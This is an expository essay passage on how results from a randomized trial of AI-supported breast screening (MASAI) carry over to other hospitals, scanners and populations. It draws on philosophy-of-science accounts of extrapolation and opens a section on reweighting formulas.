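# Transporting clinical AI trial results to new hospitals, scanners and populations

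## What a clinical AI trial shows and what a new hospital needs to know

Clinical AI tools are programs that learn from past medical images or records and help clinicians find, predict or treat disease. The strongest evidence that such a tool helps patients comes from randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides whose care includes the tool. The hospitals, machines, staff and patients in a trial make up the trial setting. The target setting is the hospital or screening programme that is thinking of buying the tool, and it will rarely match the trial setting in every respect. Methodologists have long discussed this gap under the name of external validity. Transport means using the trial result, along with information about how the two settings differ, to infer the effect the tool would have in the target setting.

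### The MASAI trial

The first randomized trial of AI in breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place in Sweden. Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each examination (double reading) and recall women for further tests if their images look suspicious.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden: Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. Of these, 172 opted out. After the radiographer had taken the images, the image archive randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, a commercial program, Transpara 1.7.0, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations with scores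 of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after looking at the images unaided. They were also told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer …*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 338 cancers detected at screening among 53,043 women in the AI group, and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The number of false alarms was almost equal (772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group), and the AI group had 44% fewer readings.

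The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity …* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds or within two years after the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so it was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The investigators had set out to show that AI reading was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

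The two sensitivity figures are calculated from different totals of known cancers. The interval rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so 80.5% is 338 out of 420 known cancers and 73.8% is 262 out of 355. Because random assignment made the groups nearly alike, the control group presumably had a similar number of cancers, which would leave about 65 undetected after screening and two years of follow-up. If the interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 76 extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. The benefit of those detections depends on how many of the tumours would have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which is encouraging, but two years is too short to see an effect on deaths.

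Hernström and colleagues say that several features of their study limit how far its results generalize. The Swedish programme starts at age 40 and recalls few women by international standards, and the study used only one make of mammography machine (GE's Senographe Pristina) and one AI product. They also had no data on race or ethnicity, although official statistics indicate that up to 35% of the targeted population has an immigrant background. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women …* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez added the readers' experience as a limitation. Of the sixteen radiologists, eleven read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had been reading them for over five years.

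### What randomization establishes

For each woman $i$ in the trial one can imagine two outcomes: $Y_i(1)$ if AI supports the reading of her images, and $Y_i(0)$ if two radiologists read them without it. The effect on her is the difference, and nobody ever observes both halves of it. Random assignment gets round this for the group as a whole. As Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, it makes everything about the patients that was already fixed, such as age or severity of disease, statistically independent of the group they end up in. The difference between the two groups' averages is then an unbiased estimate of

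$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr),$$

the average effect over the $n$ women who took part, provided that nothing after the assignment distorts the comparison. (Experienced radiologists reading mostly the AI group's images would have distorted it, for example. In MASAI the radiologists rolled a die before each session to settle which group they would read.)

The sum includes only the trial's participants. Deaton and Cartwright therefore argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that extending the estimate to any other group requires a separate justification, even when that group is the population from which the participants came. Randomization only assigns treatments among patients who are already in the trial. Those patients entered as they arrived at the clinic, which makes them a convenience sample, as *Interpreting Randomized Controlled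 Trials* (2023) points out.

MASAI's participants represent the women who attend its four sites better than most trials' participants represent their target population, because almost every woman who came for screening took part. But the trial also used only four sites, sixteen radiologists, one make of machine and one version of one AI product, and none of these were chosen at random from a larger pool. Enrolling another 100,000 women in Malmö would have narrowed the confidence intervals without making the sites, radiologists or technology more representative. This is the gap between what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us".

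Statistics alone will not show whether a trial's result applies at a new hospital. Rothwell (2006) wrote in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* that general principles are mostly enough to judge whether a trial is free from bias, but that judging its relevance to other patients often takes detailed knowledge of the disease and of how doctors manage it in routine practice. For an AI tool, one also has to know how the tool produces its effect.

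### From patient to score

Transpara could affect patients only through a sequence of steps: a patient had an image taken, the model turned the image into a score, a threshold turned the score into a flag, a clinician made a decision, and the decision led to an outcome. Fryback and Thornbury proposed a similar sequence in 1991 as a hierarchy for judging diagnostic imaging, as *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* recounts. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used the hierarchy's levels to sort the evidence on 173 commercial products, from technical accuracy up through clinical decisions and patient outcomes to effects on society. MASAI measured the sequence from end to end, but a new hospital can differ from the trial sites at every step.

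The first question is whether the hospital's patients resemble those in the trial. Most women in MASAI were between 40 and 74 and came for screening every one and a half to two years. Another programme may start screening at an older age, or serve women with a different risk of cancer or denser breasts. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity in MASAI was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, a gain of 11 points, compared with just under 7 overall. Gommers and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across density groups, and the difference may well be due to chance. If it is real, density is an effect modifier, a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends, and a hospital with more women with extremely dense breasts should expect a larger gain in sensitivity.

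A new hospital's images may also differ from those in the trial. All the MASAI images came from GE machines, but equipment varies even within Sweden. Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, which belongs to the same national programme, used Hologic equipment for its mammograms in another trial of the same years, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. In poorer conditions, the model may not get a usable image at all. Genin and Grote describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was introduced in eleven Thai clinics around 2020. It accepted only high-quality photographs and rejected more than a fifth of those taken there, many of them in bad light. In MASAI, only 0.7% of the examinations in the AI group went without a score.

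The score depends on the software version as well as the image. A retrospective Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the shares were about the same (45.0% and 44.5%). A hospital that installs the newer version will be using a somewhat different model, possibly a better one, that MASAI did not test.

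### Threshold and measures of accuracy

A model's scores have no effect until someone decides which ones call for action. In an invented example, a model has scored 1,000 patients, and later tests have established who had the disease.

| Score | With the disease | Without it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 198 | 199 |
| 1–7 | 1 | 693 | 694 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

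Prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the disease, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The threshold is the score at or above which the model flags a case. With a threshold of 10, the model flags 107 patients, including 8 of the 10 who have the disease, so its sensitivity is 80%. It does not flag 891 of the 990 healthy patients, so its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold to 8 raises sensitivity to 90%, but specificity falls to 70% and the number of flagged patients rises to 306. The recall rate is the share of all screened patients whom the clinic calls back. It would be 10.7% if the clinic called back everyone flagged at the higher threshold, but clinicians usually dismiss many of the flags.

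The ROC curve (for receiver operating characteristic) shows this trade-off over all thresholds at once. It plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, which is 1 minus specificity. Here it runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9) to (1, 1). The area under it, the AUC, is

$$0.1\cdot\tfrac{0+0.8}{2}+0.2\cdot\tfrac{0.8+0.9}{2}+0.7\cdot\tfrac{0.9+1}{2}=0.875.$$

This is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC therefore measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones, and does not depend on the threshold. If a new hospital's scanner lowers every score by one point, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 10 now flags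 nobody.

Something milder happened in the MASAI trial itself, where only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, although Transpara's preset scale should have put about a tenth at each score. If a full tenth had scored 10, a second radiologist would have had to read about 1,500 more examinations. How much work a hospital can expect to save therefore depends on how its own images are distributed across the scale.

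### Decision and outcome

The recall rate in the AI group was 2.1%, although 7.2% of examinations received the top score. Radiologists were told to recall women with extra-high scores unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false alarms low. The filtering required skilled readers, and readers differ in how they treat advice from AI. Genin and Grote cite a 2020 experiment on skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues, in which less experienced dermatologists tended to accept the AI's answer even when they had been confident in a different diagnosis, and benefited considerably overall. Experienced dermatologists benefited little, and when they gave up a confident diagnosis, the AI tended to mislead them. If mammography is similar, a hospital with junior readers might benefit more from AI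 than Malmö did but catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

Readers also change with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, reports that detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.5 for the ratio. In the whole trial it was 29% higher, which implies a difference of roughly 60% among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the program and perhaps to trust it more. The numbers in that last group are small, so chance could explain much of the increase. Still, radiologists in a hospital's first month with the tool will have had less practice with it than those in Malmö had by the end of 2022.

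How a clinic fits the model into its routine matters too. In the British GEMINI study, which Bahl (2026) describes in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, the investigators ran one AI system on 10,889 screening examinations and modelled 17 ways of using its output, including as an extra reader, as a replacement for one radiologist and as a filter for low-risk cases. In the main variant, detection rose by 10.4% and workload fell by up to 31%. All 17 used the same images and AI output, so any difference in their results comes from the routine alone. The benefit also depends on what the hospital did before it adopted the AI.

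The last link is between the clinical decision and the patient's outcome. Genin and Grote describe AI as "causally upstream of treatment", so good accuracy does not guarantee a benefit. The clinician can ignore the AI, or it can find a tumour that might never have caused harm, leading to unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes the same point about models that predict outcomes, whose value for treatment decisions remains unknown even after they have predicted well in new patients. A hospital where women wait months for a biopsy could match MASAI's detection rate and still lose part of the benefit of early detection.

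### How a learned model differs from a drug

Transport is also a problem for drug trials, since patients and care vary from place to place. But a drug is the same substance everywhere, and pharmacologists often know a good deal about how it acts. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on many old images with known diagnoses, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores agree with those diagnoses. Nobody needs to specify what the score should respond to. It may respond to the outline of a lesion, or to the noise pattern of a scanner if that scanner was in a clinic that saw many cancers. The properties of the input that the score responds to are called the model's input features, and even the developers may not know what they are.

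Genin and Grote see another difference between drug trials and AI trials. In a drug trial, it is clear how the patients' treatment differed, because some got the drug and others got a placebo. In an AI trial, researchers must find out whether the tool changed any decisions, and the mechanism they look for is an "institutional and procedural pathway" through the clinic rather than a biological one.

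A model has one large advantage over a new drug, which is that a hospital can test it on last year's patients by running it on their stored images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, where they applied an AI system to the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers had surfaced between screenings. The Norwegian comparison of software versions worked in the same way. A hospital that runs such a test on its own images can measure the model's errors on its own patients and scanners before the output affects anyone's care. The test covers the chain only as far as the threshold, so it cannot show what the hospital's radiologists would have done with the scores or how the patients would have fared.

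A country can also run a new trial. England is doing so with EDITH. The National Health Service has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But few hospitals could run their own trial, and EDITH will cover 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so applying its result to the rest of the country will also require predictions about hospitals outside the trial. What justifies using a trial result to predict how a model will perform at another hospital? Do we need to know which input features the model relies on, or is it enough to know how often it errs, and on which patients and scanners?

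## Philosophical accounts of carrying a causal result from one place to another

Philosophers of science usually call transport "extrapolation", and have debated it mostly using examples from drugs, schools and aid programmes. Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, proposes checking any such inference by writing it out as an argument. On her view, a trial result is evidence for a prediction only if it is a premise in an argument whose premises are all true and whose conclusion follows from them. The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, which is often unstated.

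This standard is strict, because nobody can be sure that every premise is true, and by this definition a prediction that turns out false never had any evidence for it. Cartwright accepts both points. She replies that people always have to take some claims on trust, but they should know which ones.

### Similarity

The simplest argument for transport runs as follows:

1. The treatment improved the outcome by a certain amount, on average, in the trial setting.
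2. The target setting is similar to the trial setting.
3. Therefore, the treatment will improve the outcome by about the same amount in the target setting.

Official guidance has often relied on this reasoning. Cartwright's *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) cites advice from the US Department of Education to look for programmes that have succeeded in at least two typical school settings, including settings similar to one's own.

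Her objection starts from a simple model of what a trial measures. Suppose that each person $u$ has the outcome

$$Y(u)=a(u)+b(u)X(u)+W(u),$$

where $X$ is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, $b$ is the amount the treatment adds for that person, and the other two terms cover everything else. A randomized trial estimates the average of $b$. But $b$ is not a fixed property of the treatment. It depends on support factors, Cartwright's term for the conditions that must be present for a cause to produce its effect. In an invented example, a treatment adds 10 points for people who have the support factors and nothing for anyone else. If half of the people in the trial have them, the average effect is 5 points. If only a fifth of the people in the target setting have them, it is 2 points, although the treatment works in exactly the same way in both places. Unless every combination of support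 factors is equally common in the two settings, the averages will match only by coincidence.

According to a World Bank blog review of their book *Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie therefore call it absurdly demanding to require the same average effect. They also object that "similar" means nothing until someone says which respects matter. Their example is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. Its investigators wrote that the results should extend only to similar families, meaning those who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, wanted to move and were organized enough to apply. Cartwright asks why this list leaves out where the cities were. In *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'* she adds that the same investigators had defended randomization by arguing that nobody knows which features of a neighbourhood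 matter. If so, nobody can tell whether another neighbourhood is similar in the right ways.

Defenders of similarity can reply that the traits on such a list need not be support factors if they tend to accompany them. Cartwright grants that relying on such traits may sometimes be the best anyone can do, but someone still has to explain why they should be good indicators, which is hard without some idea of what the support factors are. She also makes an exception for trials whose participants are a representative sample of the target population, but these are rare.

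Even a perfect match between a hospital's patients and a trial's may be undesirable. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Across all patients, the operation appeared to raise mortality by about 0.5%, but when Rothwell looked only at patients with severe narrowing, it was beneficial. A hospital that copied the trial's mix of patients would also get its poor average result, when it could instead operate only on the patients who benefit. This is why Cartwright and Hardie call the search for similar populations wasteful.

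The surgery is also a problem for a more modest version of the argument, which predicts only the direction of the effect. Cartwright says this prediction holds if the same causal laws apply in both places and the treatment affects every relevant subgroup in the same direction. If it helps some subgroups and harms others, the average effect can change sign when their proportions change.

Repeating the trial in more places can also support the inference, but repetition needs a justification too. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, contrasts measuring an electron's charge, where one good experiment is enough for all electrons, with observing a bird's colour, which the next bird may not share. She thinks causal results are often more like the bird's colour.

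### Carrying over the relative risk

Medicine has a default that asks for less similarity. The relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Simple extrapolation, the orthodox approach in evidence-based medicine, carries this ratio over and applies it to the target population's own baseline risk, meaning the risk without treatment:

1. The treatment multiplied the risk by a certain ratio in the trial setting.
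2. There is no compelling reason to think that the ratio is different in the target setting.
3. Therefore, the treatment will multiply the risk by the same ratio in the target setting.

The choice of a ratio matters whenever baseline risk changes. Suppose that in a trial 20% of untreated patients died and 15% of treated patients did. The relative risk is 0.75, and the risk difference is 5 percentage points. For patients with other baseline risks, the two measures give different predictions:

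| Risk of death without treatment | With treatment, if the ratio stays at 0.75 | With treatment, if the difference stays at 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 20% (the trial) | 15% | 15% |
| 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | −1% (impossible) |

The conflict is general. If $p$ is the baseline risk and $r$ the relative risk, the treatment lowers the risk by

$$d=p(1-r).$$

If $r$ is fixed at any value other than 1, $d$ changes in proportion to $p$, and if $d$ is fixed at any value other than 0, $r$ changes as $p$ does. So if a treatment has an effect, $r$ and $d$ cannot both stay constant across populations with different baseline risks.

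The relative risk has no special property that lets it carry over from one population to another. It never predicts a negative risk, but it can predict one above 100%. Doubling a baseline risk of 60%, for example, would give 120%. The prediction also depends on which outcome one counts. In the invented trial, survival rose from 80% to 85%, a ratio of 1.0625, while deaths fell from 20% to 15%, a ratio of 0.75. Where 40% of untreated patients die, the survival ratio predicts that about 36% of treated patients will die, whereas the ratio for deaths predicts 30%. Both are relative effects from the same trial, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

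The relative risk stays constant between settings under one condition. Suppose the treatment saves a quarter of the trial patients who would otherwise have died and kills nobody. The relative risk is then 0.75, and it will be 0.75 in the target setting exactly when the treatment can save a quarter of the patients who would otherwise die there. That fraction depends on how many of those patients have the support factors. Simple extrapolation therefore also assumes that the settings are similar, but only with respect to the patients who would die without treatment.

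The premise that nobody has a compelling reason to expect a different ratio is also an appeal to ignorance. Failing to find a difference is evidence that there is none only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it, and for many patients nobody has. According to Howick and colleagues, trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible participants, and even the antidepressants that work best in adults have doubtful effects in children.

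Doctors have to start from some estimate, and withholding a good treatment also does harm, so the decision to treat should depend on the stakes. Suppose treating gains 1 unit of benefit if the effect carries over and loses 5 units if it does not. Treating is then better than doing nothing only if the chance that the effect fails to carry over is below one in six. A doctor who has merely found no reason for doubt has not shown that the chance is that low.

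### The same causal role and its support factors

Cartwright and Hardie give up the demand for the same effect. Their argument, as the World Bank review sets it out, has a more modest conclusion:

1. The treatment helped at least some people in the trial setting.
2. It can play the same causal role in the target setting.
3. Its support factors are present for at least some people in the target setting.
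4. Therefore, it will help at least some people in the target setting.

The trial supports only premise 1. Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, insists that a shared causal role and a complete set of support factors each need separate evidence.

The idea of a support factor builds on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes, as *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) points out. A short circuit can burn down a house only if there is something flammable nearby. That combination is enough to start a fire, but it would not be enough without the short circuit. Fires can also start in other ways. Most treatments and policies are partial causes of this kind. For an AI tool, the support factors include a scanner whose images the model can read, a threshold that suits its scores on those images, and staff who act well on its flags.

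The standard example of missing support factors comes from school policy. In Tennessee, randomized trials found that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut class sizes almost in half statewide, and scores hardly improved. The Tennessee schools had spare rooms and enough qualified teachers. California suddenly needed about twice as many classrooms and teachers, so it took space from other activities and hired less qualified teachers.

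A nutrition project in Bangladesh failed for a different reason. It was modelled on a project in Tamil Nadu, India, that had given food to poor families and taught mothers how to nourish their children. World Bank evaluators credited that project and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there. After six years in Bangladesh, malnutrition was as common inside the project areas as outside, even though caregivers inside knew more about feeding children. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, explain that mothers controlled the family's food in Tamil Nadu but mothers-in-law did in Bangladesh. "Educating the mother" was therefore the wrong description of what had worked. The more abstract description "educating whoever controls the food" might have carried over.

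How a cause works also determines which support factors it needs. Hardie and Cartwright give the example of cameras that reduce theft in car parks. Cameras that work by deterring thieves should be easy to see, but cameras that work by helping the police catch thieves in the act should be hidden and need officers close by. Someone who knows only that thefts fell in another town cannot tell which kind to install. To find the support factors, Hardie and Cartwright recommend a "premortem", in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask why.

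One objection is that explanations like this are too easy to produce after the event. Howick and colleagues quote an account of the Bangladesh project in which men did the shopping and only a sizeable minority of women lived with their mothers-in-law, so educating mothers-in-law would have addressed only part of the problem. They also imagine consultants arranging for the food to go directly to the mothers, and resentful husbands and mothers-in-law then becoming abusive. A correct diagnosis could therefore have led to a harmful remedy. Cartwright answers that the prediction has to cover the policy as people will actually carry it out, and its other effects. This requirement is right, but it means planners have to know more.

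Assuming a shared causal role is also a problem. Cartwright herself thinks that the causal principles behind most policies are local, because they depend on an underlying arrangement of people, habits and technology. She found three toasters on sale in Oxford, priced from about £41 to £158, and doubts that even these have the same internal structure. Two human populations may be more alike than the three toasters, but that claim needs evidence.

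The conclusion may also be too weak to act on, because a treatment that helps some people can still harm more, as the neck surgery appeared to do. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, contrasts this modest aim with formal methods that predict the size of an effect by adjusting for differences between populations, which need stronger assumptions. The World Bank's reviewer complains that the book discusses none of the tools, such as experiments on mechanisms, that could help identify the support factors. Khosrowi defends abstract accounts in general by saying that an account of what must be true need not also explain how to find it out. The same defence could be made of Cartwright and Hardie, but a hospital or ministry would still have to find out whether the support factors are present.

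### Tendencies and "external validity"

Some causes are reliable in a much wider range of places. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears the airway of almost anyone who is choking, because it relies on structures that nearly all human bodies share. Cartwright says that such causes have a stable tendency, or capacity, meaning that they make the same contribution whenever they are present, even when other causes hide the result. For example, the earth pulls on a pin even while a magnet lifts it.

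She therefore thinks "external validity" is the wrong idea. The term suggests that a study's result either holds elsewhere or does not, so people look for the same effect in the new place. But an observed effect combines the contributions of many causes, and there is seldom reason to expect the same total elsewhere. The contribution of a single cause can carry over. This may have happened in California, where, on the usual account, smaller classes did help but worse teaching and crowded buildings cancelled the benefit. With invented numbers, smaller classes might have added 4 points to reading scores while the other changes took away 4. Someone looking for external validity would record a failure, even though the contribution had carried over in full. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, also rejects the term, arguing that it encourages poor reasoning about evidence.

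Someone who knows a cause's tendency can predict the direction of its effect without knowing how the other causes are distributed. But this prediction compares the outcome after the policy with what the outcome would have been after the same upheaval without the smaller classes. Parents in California presumably cared more about whether their children would read better than before, which cannot be predicted from the tendency alone.

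The main difficulty is finding out whether a cause has a stable tendency. Cartwright concedes that there is no systematic method for this, and that a few trials are not enough without a theory of why the cause has its power. With the pin, physicists know the strength of the magnet and how forces add up, so they can subtract the magnet's pull and find gravity still at work. Nobody can do the same subtraction for Californian schools with much precision. Without it, the evidence fits both a real benefit that other changes cancelled and one that existed only in Tennessee. Some causes also have no stable tendency. John Stuart Mill, who originated the idea, thought that such reasoning worked in physics and political economy but not in chemistry, where the behaviour of combined substances cannot be worked out by adding up what each does alone.

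### The extrapolator's circle

All these accounts require knowledge of the target setting, which leads to a problem that Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) called the extrapolator's circle. Suppose that in the trial setting a treatment X affects an outcome Y through an intermediate step Z. To justify transport, one might check that X also affects Z in the target setting and that Z affects Y there. But anyone who knows both already knows that X affects Y in the target setting, and no longer needs the trial.

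The same thing can happen with numbers. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, discusses effects that depend on some further variable. Suppose the effect of smaller classes is

$$\beta+\gamma W,$$

where $W$ is the quality of the teachers. An analyst can measure $W$ in the target schools and put it into the formula. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$, however, come from the trial, and better teachers might make more of a difference in one place than in another. The most direct way to check $\gamma$ is to vary both class size and teacher quality in the target schools, but that experiment reveals the effect itself.

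Steel's remedy is comparative process tracing, which has two steps:

1. Learn how the cause produces its effect in the population where experiments are possible.
2. Compare this mechanism with the one in the target population, but only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

Comparing the late stages of a causal process saves the most work. If every path from cause to outcome passes through a bottleneck near the end, and the cause still makes a difference at that bottleneck in the target population, then any earlier differences between the populations have not blocked the cause's influence.

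Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in some animals. People exposed to it also had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Rats were far more susceptible than mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better model for humans. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. At the second stage, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the resulting substance attached to DNA and caused a particular mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that rats were the better model, even though no one had traced the whole process in humans.

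Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's theorem supports only the qualitative claim that the cause promotes the outcome in the target population. The theorem applies if the mechanism contains no conflicting positive and negative influences and is intact in at least some members of that population. Russo also doubts that comparative process tracing suits randomized trials, which usually measure an effect without describing how it arises. There is then nothing to compare until other research describes the mechanism.

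Khosrowi sees a deeper limit. With aflatoxin, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other, but policymakers usually want to predict the effect of doing something new. His example is a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria, which works only if people hang the nets over their beds, and some people have used them for fishing instead. In a region where nobody has ever had a net, no data can show whether people with nets hang them or whether those who hang them get less malaria. Handing out nets there would answer the question, but it would also make the earlier trial unnecessary.

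He objects to relying on statistical data from the target population alone, as economists prefer to do, but he does not conclude that such predictions are hopeless. Researchers could also test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask people what they would do with a net. The interviews need care, because people may be wrong about their own future behaviour or give whatever answer gets them a free net. Interviews also could not show how far malaria will fall, however many were done, so the trial still has a purpose. Medicine is better placed than most social policy to gather this kind of evidence, because researchers can often study human cells and tissues in the laboratory without treating any patients.

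Khosrowi's later paper replaces the circle with a problem of degree, which he calls the extrapolator's bind. The problem is how much the trial result still contributes, either by changing the prediction or by making it more certain. This is less alarming because a prediction can be right and well supported even when local evidence provides nearly all the support, though the trial may then have been poor value for those who paid for it. A hospital that first tries a treatment on its own patients can accept some redundancy between the trial and its own evidence.

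### Four problems with mechanisms

Cartwright and Steel both rely on knowledge of how causes work. Howick and colleagues, who come from evidence-based medicine, think such knowledge is much less dependable than philosophers suppose. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, defends it against each of their four objections.

Their most dramatic example is drugs for irregular heartbeats. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned 1,827 patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. Ten months later, the investigators stopped two of them, encainide and flecainide, because 4.5% of the patients taking them had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful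 mechanism that nobody had suspected. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that it may be impossible to tell when it is.

Williamson replies that one can sometimes show that two populations share a mechanism without knowing its details, for instance because they are closely related species. The heart drugs are also a better argument against using mechanisms in place of a trial than against using them to transport a trial's result, because that result already includes the effects of any hidden mechanism at work in the participants. The objection still has force when a hidden mechanism operates only in the target population, as one of Williamson's own cases illustrates. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lowered its rating of the plasticizer DEHP because the chemical caused liver tumours in rats and mice through a process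 that experts considered irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers had found other pathways that did matter in humans.

Another objection is that researchers usually discover mechanisms under tightly controlled conditions. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But in a clinical study it did not appear to lower the concentrations of certain steroids, presumably because the body compensated. Williamson answers that all of science has this problem, including trials with strict entry criteria, so it gives no reason to prefer trials alone.

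Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. So a mechanism that two populations share may not have the same effect in both. Williamson replies that clinical studies are needed to detect such reactions, but that only an understanding of the mechanism can explain them and improve treatment. Howick and colleagues suspect that this assumes a regularity that bodies may not have. Even so, a doctor deciding which patients are at risk of a paradoxical reaction has little to go on besides past cases and some account of why they happened.

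The remaining objection is that Steel never escaped the extrapolator's circle. To show that humans metabolize aflatoxin as rats do, researchers had to study humans or human tissue, and Howick and colleagues argue that this made the rats redundant. They also complain that the human evidence came from blood samples in the laboratory and did not include clinical outcomes. These complaints conflict, because laboratory samples can show that the poison damages human DNA in the same way without showing that cancer follows, and the evidence linking it to cancer came from the rats.

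Williamson makes the same point with the IARC's assessment of benzo[a]pyrene. No human studies had measured both exposure to this chemical and the relevant cancers. The agency still concluded that it causes cancer in humans, because there was excellent evidence both that it causes cancer in animals and that the mechanism is similar in humans, though neither would have been enough alone. The agency declined to make the same inference for d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats, because the process depends on a protein that only male rats have. Williamson's argument convincingly answers the charge of circularity, but it covers only whether a substance can cause a disease. A decision about treatment also needs some idea of how large the effect will be.

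Williamson also requires evidence that no other mechanism in the target population cancels the helpful or harmful one, since both might be present there. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol damages the arteries of rabbits, and he had good evidence that the same mechanism exists in humans. But rats did not develop the disease, which suggested that some species have a counteracting mechanism, and his experiments could not rule out that humans were among them.

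Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms is sometimes enough to decide whether a trial result applies to other patients. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a CT scan can show which kind a patient had. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials with patients aged 18 to 65, then killed a number of elderly patients in routine use. Doctors could have anticipated this, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. In both examples, one known difference is enough to justify withholding the drug from a group of patients, but justifying its use in a new group would require ruling out every difference that matters, including those nobody has thought of. Howick and colleagues therefore suggest introducing promising treatments slowly and changing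 them in response to what happens.

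## The mathematics of transport, applied to a model that informs decisions

Cartwright and Steel explain what a hospital needs to find out before it relies on a trial from elsewhere, but not how to turn the findings into a predicted effect. Statisticians do this by reweighting the trial's patients. Computer scientists have added diagrams that show when reweighting gives the right answer and when a different formula is needed.

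### Reweighting the trial's patients

In an invented trial, an AI tool finds 3 extra cancers per 1,000 women at their first screen and 1 extra per 1,000 women at a repeat screen. Screening history is therefore an effect modifier. If 20% of the women in the trial were having their first screen, the average gain was

$$0.2\times 3+0.8\times 1=1.4$$

extra cancers per 1,000. In a new programme where 60% are having their first screen, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

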